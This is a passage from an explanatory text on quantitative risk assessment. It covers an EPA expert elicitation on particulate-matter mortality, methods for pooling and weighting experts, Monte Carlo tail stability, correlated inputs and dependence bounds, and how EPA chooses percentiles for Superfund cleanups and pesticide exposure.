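Two interviewers, one a specialist in elicitation and the other in particle exposure, spent about eight hours with each expert. After the introduction, they spent roughly half the remaining time on the evidence. The experts wrote possible sources of error on cards and ranked them, and the interviewers brought up evidence for opposing views. The interviewers asked for numbers only after this discussion, starting with the extremes to prevent anchoring, but some experts found this unnatural and began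 with the median.

The experts could see their distributions on a screen and compare the implied number of deaths with deaths from causes such as smoking. In June they met again and looked at everyone's results, which were identified only by letters. Four experts then made changes, but only one of them changed his percentiles, and the average estimate of avoided deaths rose by about 1%.

### What the experts answered

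The table gives the estimated fall in mortality, in percent per µg/m³, at the higher concentrations. In the last column, "yes" means the expert's distribution already includes the possibility that particles don't cause the deaths.

| Expert | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Probability of causation | Causation included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.29–2.9 | 95% | Yes |
| B | 1.2 | 0.20–2.6 | 98% | No |
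| C | 1.2 | 0.40–2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| D | 0.90 | 0.35–1.4 | 95% | No |
| E | 2.0 | 1.0–3.0 | 99% | No |
| F | 1.1 | 0.77–1.6 | 100% | Yes |
| G | 1.0 | 0.70–1.3 | 70% | No |
| H | 0.70 | 0–2.0 | 90% | Yes |
| I | 1.3 | 0.38–2.1 | 95% | No |
| J | 0.90 | 0.15–2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| K | 0.70 | 0.10–1.3 | 35% | No |
| L | 1.0 | 0.20–1.6 | 99% | No |

Four experts gave different answers for cleaner air. K lowered his median to 0.4% below 16 µg/m³, and he thought there was an even chance of a threshold below which particles do no harm. F lowered his median to 0.93% at 7 µg/m³ and below. At 10 µg/m³ and below, B lowered the bottom of his interval to 0.10%, and L kept the same percentiles but cut his probability of causation to 75%.

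Industrial Economics reports medians from 0.7% to 1.6% in its summary, but the full range in its detailed results is 0.4% to 2.0%. The summary range leaves out Expert E's median of 2.0% and Expert K's lower figure for cleaner air.

The experts also disagreed about how uncertain the effect is. Expert A's 90% interval is about three times as wide as Expert F's. Most of the intervals are wider than those in the main published studies, as the National Research Council committee had hoped. But width alone doesn't show that an expert is well calibrated, and nobody can check these intervals without knowing the true effect.

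The average of the twelve medians is about 1.1%, more than three times the pilot's combined mean from two years earlier. Industrial Economics attributes the increase mainly to new research and says the change of panel may also have contributed. An assessor who had treated the pilot's distributions as settled would soon have had to replace them.

### How the study handled causation

An association between dirty air and deaths could have some other cause, so the experts had to judge both whether particles kill people and how many they kill if they do. The firm let each expert combine the two uncertainties in one distribution or give them separately. If an expert gave them separately, the firm planned to combine them by simulation. For an expert who was 95% sure of causation, the simulation would use his distribution 95% of the time and zero the other 5%.

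At the June meeting, several experts objected. One said he couldn't fully ignore causation when estimating the size of the effect, so combining the two might count the same doubt twice. Another suggested that the two probabilities might not be independent, in which case multiplying them would be wrong. The firm left the combined distributions out of its report, so readers can't directly compare the experts who included causation with those who didn't.

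The difference is small for most of the panel but very large for K. He was only 35% sure of causation, so his combined distribution would have a 65% probability of no effect, a median of zero instead of 0.7%, and a mean of about 0.25%. For G, who was 70% sure, the median would fall only from 1.0% to about 0.9%, though the distribution would still include a 30% probability of no effect.

### Reporting the experts separately or together

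Industrial Economics published the twelve distributions separately. EPA's Science Advisory Board had advised the agency to present every judgment and examine why the experts disagreed before considering whether to combine them. One reviewer of the pilot had also pointed out that a combined distribution might be one no expert would endorse.

The lake shows how this can happen. Suppose one biologist puts the median intake at 4 grams a day and another puts it at 16, each with a log standard deviation of 0.2. The usual way to pool their distributions is a weighted average:

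Pooled density = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

With equal weights, the pooled median is 8 grams, a value that both biologists consider very unlikely. Poulter's example of a compass needle that points east shows the same problem. The lake fails if the median intake is above about 7.6 grams, so the pooled distribution gives a 50% probability of failure, even though one biologist is nearly certain that the lake passes and the other that it fails. A manager would do better to find out why they disagree.

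Still, a manager who has to decide about the lake will probably combine two separate distributions informally. Pooling at least makes the weights visible. As a compromise, another reviewer of the pilot suggested running each expert's distribution through the benefits model and pooling only the results.

As a test, the firm removed one expert at a time and weighted the rest equally. Removing E lowered the average number of avoided deaths by 8%, removing K raised it by 8%, and removing any of the others changed it by less than 4%. No single expert dominated the result. Because it removes only one person at a time, the test is less able to detect a bias that several experts share.

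Equal weights are simple and leave the analyst little room to favour anyone. Some of the pilot's experts said they would be most comfortable with equal weights if the firm had to combine the results. But the firm had chosen the panel to represent the range of respected opinion, and it had no data on how common each opinion was. Giving K a twelfth of the weight could therefore overstate or understate how common his doubts were among scientists.

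### Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions in their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will learn them later. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in these bands. With p for these expected shares and s for the actual ones, the analyst calculates:

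Discrepancy = sum of s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a discrepancy at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it by comparing 2 × (number of questions) × discrepancy to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The weight is this score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower distributions.

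Suppose the two biologists each answer twenty test questions. For the biologist who said 4 grams, the four bands contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers. For the one who said 16, the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Their calibration scores are 0.62 and 0.006. If their distributions are about equally narrow, the first biologist gets 99% of the weight, and the probability that the lake fails drops from 50% to about 1%. If the biologists had swapped test results, the probability would be about 99%.

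This has a clear advantage over equal weights because it uses evidence about how good each expert's judgments are. But the decision about the lake now depends on twenty questions about something else. If those questions are a poor guide to knowledge of local fishing, the method can give the better-informed expert almost no weight.

Industrial Economics decided against test questions because it doubted it could find a set equally fair to epidemiologists, toxicologists and a physician. Scores might not have been comparable if each discipline had its own questions. The firm relied instead on training, workshops and feedback to improve calibration. Some evidence suggests that experts can do well in their own field. Weather forecasters get regular feedback on their predictions, for example, and exposure experts who predicted benzene levels in one EPA region were relatively well calibrated.

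Six outside reviewers, including Morgan, also commented on an August 2006 draft of the study. Mansfield and Patil (2006) summarized their comments in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, a memo dated eight days after the final report.

### How EPA used the results

EPA used the pilot in its uncertainty analyses for a 2004 rule on diesel engines in off-road vehicles and for two air pollution measures in 2005. It intended to use the full study in the same way. To turn an expert's estimate into a number of lives, an analyst can use this formula:

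Deaths avoided = population × death rate × (e^(β × reduction in PM2.5) − 1)

Here β is the expert's percentage divided by 100. Suppose two million adults die each year and the average concentration falls from 12 to 11 µg/m³. E's median then gives about 40,000 fewer deaths a year, and K's gives about 8,000 before adjusting for K's doubts about causation. Since avoided deaths make up most of the benefits, the choice of expert could determine whether an expensive rule appears worthwhile.

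In early 2026, news organizations reported that EPA would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5. The agency said its earlier figures had suggested more precision than the science supported. That is a fair objection to a single dollar figure, but the elicitation was meant to address that problem by giving a range. If an analysis has a dollar figure for costs and none for avoided deaths, a reader may value those avoided deaths at zero, which is outside the range that most of the twelve experts considered likely.

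### Why the experts had something to work from

All twelve experts based their judgments on large cohort studies, in which researchers follow thousands of people for years and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. The two most important were the Six Cities study, which found a 1.3% fall in mortality per µg/m³, and an American Cancer Society study, which found 0.6%. Most of the experts' medians are between those figures.

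Much of the disagreement was about how to correct these results. The Cancer Society's volunteers were richer and better educated than the average American, and the study used a single air monitor to represent a whole metropolitan area. A later analysis of the Los Angeles participants estimated exposure by zip code and found an effect two to three times as large. Some experts raised their estimates because of this, while others hesitated to generalize from one city. A reader can trace each median back to published measurements and see how the expert adjusted them.

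Nine of the twelve experts used the same 2002 analysis of the Cancer Society data to set their medians, so the twelve answers are not independent evidence. If the cohort studies share an undetected error, the experts probably share it too, and pooling or weighting their answers will not remove it.

For the full study, Industrial Economics also dropped its questions about which kinds of particles may be more harmful than others. EPA was interested in the subject, but the pilot's experts and the scientists at the symposium said there was too little research for meaningful judgments. They were specialists in the health effects of particles, and researchers could in principle measure the answer. A panel on AI catastrophe would have even less to go on, since it would have no cohort study to correct.

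## Testing the upper tail of the result

Superfund managers usually base a cleanup decision on a percentile of risk between the 90th and the 99.9th, the range where a simulated distribution is least reliable. The simulation may be too short, an input distribution may have the wrong shape in its tail, or the model may treat related inputs as independent. Running the simulation longer reduces only the first of these errors.

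| Source of error | How to test for it | Do more runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Repeat the simulation with new random numbers and different lengths | Yes |
| Wrong tail shape | Try other curves that fit the data about equally well | No |
| Ignored dependence | Try a range of correlations, and calculate bounds | No |

### How many runs are enough

Condition 6 requires an assessor to report numerical stability, meaning how far the centre and upper tail of the result move as the number of runs increases. Under Principle 9, EPA tells assessors always to use more runs than they think necessary, and ideally to repeat the simulation with separate sequences of random numbers. They should also record the seed, the number the computer uses to generate its random draws, so that a reviewer can reproduce the results. Repeating a simulation with the same seed gives the same answer, so it does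 not test stability.

The tail takes more runs to estimate reliably than the centre because fewer results fall there. For the lake, the true 99.9th percentile of risk is 6.7 in 10,000. Only about ten results in a simulation of 10,000 runs will be above it, and the number could easily be six or fifteen. Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* describes how to calculate the resulting error. Each run has the same independent chance of falling at or below the true percentile, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. The next table applies this to the lake, using, for example, the tenth-largest of 10,000 results as the estimate of the 99.9th percentile. In 95% of simulations, the estimate will be within the range shown.

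| Runs | 95th percentile of risk, per 10,000 | 99.9th percentile of risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90–1.26 | 4.0–23 |
| 10,000 | 1.00–1.12 | 5.5–8.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.04–1.07 | 6.3–7.3 |
| True value | 1.06 | 6.7 |

The lake should fail at the 95th percentile, because its risk there is 1.06 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000. Its chance of passing by luck is about one in four with 1,000 runs, about one in fifty with 10,000, and negligible with 100,000. A sensible test of stability is whether the remaining error is small compared with the distance between the estimate and the limit.

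This is the easiest of the errors to fix. An appendix to EPA's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001) notes that a computer could already do 10,000 runs of most one-dimensional models in under a minute. Run length is still a concern in two-dimensional analyses. The earlier example has 5,000 draws in each inner loop, so only about five results in each simulated population are above the 99.9th percentile.

Assessors with slow models can use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input distribution into slices of equal probability and draws from every slice, so both ends are well represented. EPA says this method needs fewer runs than simple random sampling to reach the same precision. The ranges in the table are for simple random sampling.

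### Curves that agree until the tail

Suppose a survey of anglers gives good estimates of the median fish intake (8 grams a day) and the 95th percentile (41 grams), but little information about higher intakes. Many curves pass through both points. The table compares the lognormal curve used so far with the Weibull, which engineers often use to model the time until a part fails, and the log-logistic, which looks like a lognormal but has a heavier tail.

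| Percentile of intake, g/day | Weibull | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 90th | 31 | 29 | 27 |
| 95th | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 99th | 67 | 82 | 104 |
| 99.9th | 106 | 176 | 379 |

Combining each curve with the usual distribution for years of fishing, by numerical integration, gives almost the same 95th percentile of risk, at 1.08, 1.06 and 1.06 in 10,000. The 99.9th percentiles differ more, at 5.5, 6.7 and 10.8 in 10,000. The choice among these curves therefore matters to a manager who decides at the 99.9th percentile but not to one who decides at the 95th.

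More data would help to choose a curve, but it takes a lot. Haas (1997), in *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments*, compared the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and inverse Gaussian curves. Their upper tails differed more when the standard deviation was larger than the mean, and telling the curves apart reliably then took more than 200 measurements. The standard deviation of the lake's lognormal intake distribution is 1.3 times its mean, so the survey of 100 local anglers considered earlier would probably be too small to settle the shape of the tail.

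The problem is worse for rarer outcomes. *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, 2019) notes that estimated probabilities of catastrophic events can be sensitive to the tails of the input models.

A wrong or doubtful input tail sometimes makes the results unstable. Under Principle 9, an assessor whose tail results don't settle should check the quality of the information about the input tails. The log-logistic curve in the table is an extreme case. Its variance is infinite, so the variance of the simulated risks would never settle, however long the simulation ran. Stable results don't show that the tail is right, though, because a simulation with the Weibull curve would settle quickly even if the true distribution were log-logistic.

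EPA considers it good practice to show that other reasonable distributions would not significantly change the risk anywhere between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles. The risk estimate for the lake would pass this test at the 95th percentile but fail it at the 99.9th.

Assessors can also truncate a curve at a plausible minimum or maximum. EPA's example limits adult body weight to 30–180 kg, though it notes that some adults fall outside that range. The maximum matters most for inputs that multiply the risk, and the minimum for inputs that divide it. If nobody at the lake can fish for more than 70 years, the 95th percentile of risk falls from 1.06 to 1.02 in 10,000, and the 99.9th from 6.7 to 6.0. That limit is easy to defend because human lifespans are limited. A limit on daily fish intake would be harder to justify, and EPA advises caution and consultation with people who know the site.

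### Inputs that rise and fall together

So far the lake example has assumed that fish intake is unrelated to years of fishing. But keen anglers may eat more fish and also fish for more years. Condition 4 requires the assessor to account for such correlations. Under Principle 14, EPA considers this particularly important for the most influential inputs and for decisions about the upper end of the distribution. The assessor has no data on this correlation at the lake, so has to try a range of values for it.

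For two lognormal inputs that multiply each other, with correlation ρ between their logarithms, the calculation needs only one extra term:

Log variance of risk = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

The lake's log standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.8. With ρ = 0.5, the log variance rises from 1.64 to 2.44.

| Correlation | Median risk, per 10,000 | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Anglers above one in 10,000 |
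|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 6.7 | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.35 | 10.6 | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.68 | 16 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 33 | 13% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two inputs raises the 95th percentile by 59% and more than doubles the 99.9th, because high values coincide more often. About one angler in 80 is in the top 5% for both inputs, compared with one in 400 when the inputs are independent.

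The table also shows that the original decision was fragile. A correlation of −0.05 would bring the 95th percentile down to the limit, and a small survey could not distinguish a correlation that weak from zero.

EPA gives a similar example, prompted by a study of 250 anglers on the Savannah River in South Carolina. People who ate larger portions of fish also tended to eat fish somewhat more often. EPA ran 5,000 draws at each of three rank correlations and compared people's intake of a chemical with an advisory level of 7.0 micrograms a day.

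| Rank correlation | Median intake, micrograms/day | 95th percentile | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The assumed correlation determines whether intake at the 97.5th percentile is below, at or above the advisory level. The inputs EPA lists would give an average intake of about 0.4 micrograms a day, not the 1.6 to 2.0 EPA reports, so only the comparison between the rows is useful.

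Ignoring dependence can make the tail too large as well as too small. In EPA's example of the surf scoter, a diving duck, the largest birds don't eat the least food, but a simulation that draws body weight and food intake separately can produce large birds that do. EPA says that ignoring such a relation may understate the tails. But for a dose per kilogram of body weight, it would overstate them, because the simulation would include small ducks that eat as much as large ones. The direction of the error depends on whether the related inputs change the risk in the same direction or in opposite directions. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment* likewise finds that leaving out correlations can make the variance of a result too large or too small, and offers a way to predict which using little data.

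### Building dependence into the model

EPA prefers that an assessor change the model to represent why two inputs are related. At the lake, age might be a common cause, since retired anglers have more time to fish and may have fished there for decades. The assessor could then simulate retired and working anglers separately. EPA also warns that an unmeasured factor like age can create a correlation between two inputs that don't affect each other, or hide a real correlation.

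If the assessor can't change the model, simulation software can draw inputs with a chosen rank correlation. The assessor must also choose a pattern of dependence, because many patterns have the same correlation. Two inputs might be moderately related throughout, or unrelated for most people and closely related for the heaviest consumers. The second pattern would have more effect on the upper tail. A copula is a function that specifies the whole pattern separately from the distribution of each input. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (Haas 1999) shows that the method used to generate correlated inputs can substantially affect the results. A reviewer therefore can't reproduce the tail if the assessor reports only "a correlation of 0.5".

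With more than two related inputs, the correlations also have to be consistent with one another. EPA suggests consulting a statistician at that point.

Sometimes the arithmetic itself creates a dependence. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, considers an analyst who knows the distributions of A and of the product C = A × B, and wants the distribution of B. Because C depends on A, simulating C divided by A as though they were independent gives the wrong answer. In Ferson's example, the log standard deviation of B is about 0.17, but the simulation would give 0.22. Anyone working backwards from an acceptable distribution of risk to a cleanup level can make this mistake. Correcting it requires a different calculation, called deconvolution, rather than more runs.

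### When dependence can be left out

Some analysts reply that correlations usually make little difference. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb about when an assessor can safely ignore correlations, because they are often hard to estimate. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, tested pairs of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular inputs by adding, multiplying and dividing them. Including a correlation had a relatively small effect overall, but changing the shapes of the input distributions could have a large one. Earlier work had found that correlations had little effect on the main part of the resulting distribution unless both the correlation and the variances were large.

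The lake example is consistent with this. Its median risk is the same at every correlation, but its inputs vary widely and the decision depends on the tail. If both log standard deviations were 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the 95th percentile by only 11%. The effect is also small when one input accounts for nearly all the variation. With log standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.1, the increase would be 8%.

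"Central results" has to mean the median, though, because dependence between inputs changes the mean when they are multiplied, but not when they are added. At the lake, a correlation of 0.5 raises the mean risk from 0.29 to 0.44 in 10,000, or by about half. If the correlation is real and the model leaves it out, an assessor who uses the mean to estimate total cancers among anglers would understate the total by about a third.

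Whether shape matters more than correlation depends on how much the assessor knows. For the lake, choosing between uniform, triangular and log-uniform shapes with the same range changed the 95th percentile of risk by a factor of up to 1.7, about as much as a correlation of 0.5 did. Choosing between curves with the same median and 95th percentile of intake changed it by only 2%. So Bukowski and colleagues' result is a good reason to work on the shapes first when there are few data, but it doesn't justify skipping the correlation afterwards.

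### Bounds that hold under any dependence

An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can calculate the best and worst cases. The starting point is a pair of inequalities named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any two events E and F, the probability that both happen has these limits:

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

In the earlier example, a tank overflows only if its pump and its alarm both fail, and each has a 10% probability of failure. If they fail independently, the probability of an overflow is 1%. Whatever the dependence between them, it is between 0 and 10%. It would be 10% if, for instance, a power cut caused every failure. These bounds depend only on the separate probabilities, so they also apply to the steps of an argument about AI catastrophe.

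Similar bounds exist for products and sums of whole distributions. Ferson multiplies two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and calculates the probability that the product is above 14. It is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 25% without that assumption. A longer simulation would only estimate the 6.5% more precisely.

Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 does not cover this range either, as Ferson points out, because correlation describes only one kind of relation. The lake shows how much it can miss:

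| Assumption about intake and years of fishing | Anglers above one in 10,000 | 95th percentile of risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.5% | 1.06 |
| Any correlation from −1 to 1, in the formula above | 0–13% | 0.18–2.5 |
| Any dependence | 0–25% | 0.13–4.4 |

Another pattern could put more anglers over the limit than perfect correlation does. Perfect correlation pairs the heaviest consumers with the most years, which puts a few anglers far above the limit. Spreading the high values around could give more anglers just enough of each to exceed it.

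One objection is that the worst case requires an arrangement nobody would expect among real anglers. The manager at the lake also can't tell from the bounds whether the site passes. The assessor would like to rule out the strange cases, but in 1996 Ferson knew of no general way to calculate the narrowest possible bounds from partial knowledge, such as a known correlation. The bounds are most useful when the whole range is on one side of the limit, because the assessor then doesn't need to worry about dependence.

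Ferson's view that the assessor should not narrow the range by judgment depends on treating risk as a frequency. He thinks an analyst's beliefs have no place in a public health assessment, except in clearly labelled what-if calculations. He concedes that most probability theorists disagree. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can reasonably give the strange arrangements little weight, as long as the report says so. Principle 14 allows this, since it calls for a range of assumed dependences, not every possible one.

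### Recording what is known about the tail

Under Principle 9, EPA wants a written discussion of how good the information about the input tails is, in addition to the stability results. A reviewer could not judge the fish survey from a table showing that the 99.9th percentile stays between 6.6 and 6.9 in 10,000 over several simulations of a million runs.

Suppose the survey from the other state covered 250 anglers. About twelve of them would have eaten more than the true 95th percentile, but there is a 78% chance that none ate more than the true 99.9th. In the written account, the assessor should explain that the upper end of the intake distribution comes from the lognormal curve, not from observed anglers. The assessor should also give the results for the Weibull and log-logistic curves, and say where they truncated any distribution and why.

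The account should also state that no data support the assumption of independence. If the manager pays for a local survey, it should collect both fish intake and years of fishing from each angler, because separate surveys could establish the distribution of each input but not how the two are related.

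## Choosing the percentile that decides a cleanup

The lake's risk is 0.66 in 10,000 at the 90th percentile, 1.06 at the 95th and 6.7 at the 99.9th. To decide whether the lake needs a cleanup, the manager needs one of these figures to compare with the level of concern. At Superfund sites, the percentile used for this decision represents the person with the reasonable maximum exposure (RME). EPA recommends choosing a percentile between the 90th and the 99.9th, with the 95th as the starting point. In 1997, a presidential and congressional commission had identified the 95th as an appropriate description of high-end exposure.

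The manager also has to choose the level of concern, which for cancer is between one in a million and one in 10,000.

### From a percentile to a cleanup level

If the risk is unacceptable, the assessor calculates a preliminary remediation goal, the concentration at which the RME person's risk would just equal the target. Risk at the lake is proportional to the concentration in the fish, so the formula is:

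Goal = present concentration × target risk / risk at the chosen percentile

The fish now contain 0.5 mg/kg. For a target of one in 10,000 at the 95th percentile, the goal is 0.5 × 1 / 1.06, or 0.47 mg/kg. The table gives the goal in mg/kg for other choices.

| Percentile | Target of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 95th | 0.47 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
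| 99th | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 99.9th | 0.074 | 0.0074 | 0.00074 |

All twelve goals come from one risk distribution. The choice of percentile changes the goal tenfold, and the choice of target risk changes it a hundredfold. A strict choice of one can offset a lax choice of the other. For example, keeping 99.9% of anglers below a risk of one in 10,000 requires almost the same concentration as keeping 90% of them below one in 100,000. So a manager who announces only that the decision uses the 99.9th percentile has said little about how protective it is.

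Both are policy choices. The assessor can estimate how many anglers would exceed a given risk, but not how many should be allowed to, or how much extra cancer risk is tolerable. EPA's *Responses to Public Comments* (2000), which defends a percentile for pesticides in food, says such a threshold combines scientific considerations and societal values. Ecological assessments also reflect such values. For an endangered species, EPA wants as high a percentile as practicable, because harm to even one animal is undesirable. For most other species, the aim is a stable population, and some individuals may face a higher risk.

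The target for a cleanup can also be stricter than the level that triggers it. EPA generally sees no need for action when the RME person's total cancer risk is below one in 10,000, unless there is environmental harm or a breach of a legal standard. But once a cleanup is needed, its goal starts at a cancer risk of one in a million if no existing standard is protective enough. At the 95th percentile, a lake with 0.47 mg/kg in its fish might need no action, while this lake, at 0.50 mg/kg, could start with a goal of 0.0047 mg/kg.

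That may not be the final cleanup level. The manager still has to weigh feasibility, permanence, cost and acceptance by the state and the community, and may find a goal based purely on risk impracticable.

### Reasons to move from the 95th percentile

The manager may choose a lower percentile, such as the 90th, if there is enough site information to show that the risk estimate is probably too high. If the estimate may be too low, or is very uncertain, EPA suggests a higher percentile, such as the 98th or 99th. The table sorts the main factors EPA mentions. EPA doesn't say whether some of them favor a lower or higher percentile, so the last two rows are partly inferred.

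| Factor | Points to a lower percentile | Points to a higher percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data | Railroad workers are at the site 100 days a year, but the assessor used the national default of 250 | The assessor tested only fish fillets, but people also eat the organs, where the metal collects |
| Site and population | Grass covers the soil, or the body absorbs little of the chemical | People depend on fish, game or home-grown produce from the site |
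| Tests on people | Blood or urine tests show no unusual exposure | Tests show more exposure than the model predicts |
| Toxicity | The toxicity value already protects sensitive people | The value comes from healthy workers, or the illness is severe or irreversible |

These factors can conflict, and EPA has no formula for weighing them. In its example of a metal in residential soil, the soil sampling is sound, the body absorbs little of the metal, lawns cover the yards, and residents' test results are normal. But the two most influential inputs come from generic national data. EPA concludes that the assessment probably overstates the risk, which supports a percentile no higher than the 95th.

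Changing the percentile is a crude way to correct a known error. The default for railroad workers overstates their exposure by a factor of 2.5. At the lake, moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile would lower the risk estimate by a factor of only 1.6, and moving to the 99th would raise it by a factor of 2.4. These factors depend on how much risk varies among anglers, not on the size of the error. If the log standard deviation of risk were 0.3 instead of 1.28, moving to the 99th percentile would add only about 23%. It makes more sense to correct the input when the error is known, and to change the percentile only for doubts that nobody can quantify.

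A highly exposed group may also need its own assessment, and EPA allows the assessor to treat it as a separate population. Suppose some families at the lake depend on its fish and have a median intake of 30 grams a day, with the same spread as other anglers. Keeping the risk at or below one in 10,000 for 95% of this group would require a concentration of 0.13 mg/kg. If these families were few, the 95th percentile for all anglers might not reflect their risk.

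In EPA's example of a former nuclear energy site, changing the percentile settled a dispute about inputs. The 95th percentile gave a cleanup goal of 200 picocuries of plutonium per gram of soil. Nearby communities objected that many of the exposure assumptions were not specific to the site, and that people were exposed more often and for longer than the model assumed. Their own assumptions gave a goal of 75. The manager could have paid for a survey, but decided that the extra cleanup was affordable and offered a goal based on the 99th percentile. The communities quickly agreed, and work went ahead after years of limited progress, although the agreement did not establish how often people were actually exposed.

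### What the percentile refers to

If the distribution describes variability among anglers, a cleanup to 0.47 mg/kg leaves one angler in twenty with a risk above one in 10,000. The RME range suits this case because it is meant to identify a highly exposed person in a population.

If the distribution instead describes uncertainty about a risk that all the anglers share, the same cleanup leaves a 5% chance that every angler is above the limit. The percentile is then the degree of confidence that the shared risk is within the limit, and EPA recommends no starting value for it. An AI catastrophe model would also lack a recommended starting value, because it estimates the probability of a single event, not how risk varies from person to person.

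When an assessment contains both variability and uncertainty, EPA asks the manager to decide which percentile represents the RME person and how to use the information about uncertainty. In the two-dimensional analysis of the lake, the median fish intake was uncertain, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. A cleanup goal of 0.47 mg/kg then gives an even chance that no more than 5% of anglers are above the limit. To be 95% sure of this, the manager would need a goal of 0.21 mg/kg.

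Moving to the 99th percentile of variability without the two-dimensional analysis would have given almost the same answer, 0.20 mg/kg, but only by coincidence. If the log standard deviation for the uncertain median were 1.0, the manager would need 0.09 mg/kg to be equally sure, but the 99th percentile would still give 0.20 mg/kg.

If the assessor mixes variability and uncertainty in one simulation, the 95th percentile gives a goal of 0.41 mg/kg. The next table compares this lake with another that has the same mixed distribution, although its anglers are much more alike and the assessor knows much less about them.

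| | This lake | The other lake |
|---|---|---|
| Log standard deviation among anglers | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| Log standard deviation for uncertainty | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Goal from the mixed 95th percentile, mg/kg | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chance that over 5% of anglers are above the limit | 38% | 13% |
| Chance that over half of them are | Almost none | 4% |

The mixed percentile does have a consistent meaning, in that the expected share of anglers above the limit is 5% at both lakes. But the rule treats the lakes as identical, even though the first will probably have a few anglers above the limit and the second has a small chance of having most of them above it. A manager could reasonably want a stricter goal for either one. Mixing can also lead a manager to count the same uncertainty twice. Moving to the 99th percentile because fish intake is uncertain lowers the goal to 0.16 mg/kg, but the mixed distribution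 already included that uncertainty.

EPA suggests showing managers separate graphs for variability and uncertainty. Its example is again plutonium, with a target risk of one in 100,000, but the figures differ from those in the dispute above. On the variability graph, the cleanup goal is about 75 picocuries per gram at the 95th percentile and either 100 or 125 at the 90th (EPA's text and caption disagree). Even at 25, the lowest concentration tried, the 99.9th percentile of risk is above the target. On the uncertainty graph, the 90% interval for the 95th percentile gives goals from 25 to 250. The manager may decide this range is too wide to set a goal and look for the main sources of uncertainty first.

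### Why the pesticide office uses the 99.9th percentile

Under EPA's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure* (2000), the agency's pesticide office generally takes the 99.9th percentile of the amount of a pesticide that people eat in a day and compares it with a dose considered safe for one day. The safe dose is usually at least 100 times lower than a dose that had no observed effect in animals. The policy covers one pesticide at a time, and only in food. Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure as a Threshold of Concern* (2003) takes the same approach.

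One of the office's reasons is the size of the exposed population. If 1,000 people fish at the lake, using the 95th percentile leaves 50 above the limit. Nearly everyone in the United States, about 270 million people at the time, eats food with pesticide residues, so using the 95th percentile could leave 13.5 million above the safe dose every day. Using the 99.9th would leave 270,000. The pesticide distribution is also made up of single-day exposures, whereas the lake distribution is made up of people's lifetime risks. EPA estimates that a typical person would exceed the safe dose once every two to three years at the 99.9th percentile, compared with once every few months at the 99th.

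The other reason is that the simulation uses more realistic data. For rough screening, the office assumes that farmers treat every crop on which the pesticide is allowed and that all residues are at the legal maximum. It then uses the 95th percentile. For one widely used pesticide, this put the exposure of children aged one to six at 1,610% of the safe dose. A simulation with realistic residues put it at 67%, even at the 99.9th percentile.

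Industry groups and other critics replied that EPA had made its standard stricter. One commenter in EPA's *Responses to Public Comments* called the policy a penalty for using better science, since the lower estimates came from better data and did not justify a stricter percentile. That seems partly right. Realistic data explain why a higher percentile is workable, but the need for one depends on how many people exceed the safe dose and how often. EPA also had less freedom than a Superfund manager to consider cost, because the law required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" and did not let it balance risks against benefits.

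Critics also doubted the data. The US Department of Agriculture had surveyed about 12,000 people for three days each, and cautioned against using the results to estimate very high consumption of particular foods. One commenter argued that a reliable 99.9th percentile of exposure requires food and residue data that are reliable to the 99.95th. EPA answered that high exposures seldom came from extreme meals, since two or three apples or peaches could be enough to cause one. The lake example supports part of this answer, because an angler whose intake and years of fishing are both only at their 98.6th percentiles reaches the 99.9th percentile of risk. But the example doesn't show that the estimate is precise, and EPA warns in RAGS 3A that figures this far into the tail may be neither accurate nor plausible.

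Farm and pesticide groups petitioned EPA in 1998 and later sued, arguing that the policy was in effect a binding rule and needed formal rulemaking. EPA denied the petition, but it removed the word "must" from a key sentence and said that the 99.9th percentile was not a "bright line". Officials can depart from it if, for example, the result depends heavily on a few doubtful survey answers, but EPA expected to keep the 99.9th percentile in the vast majority of cases.

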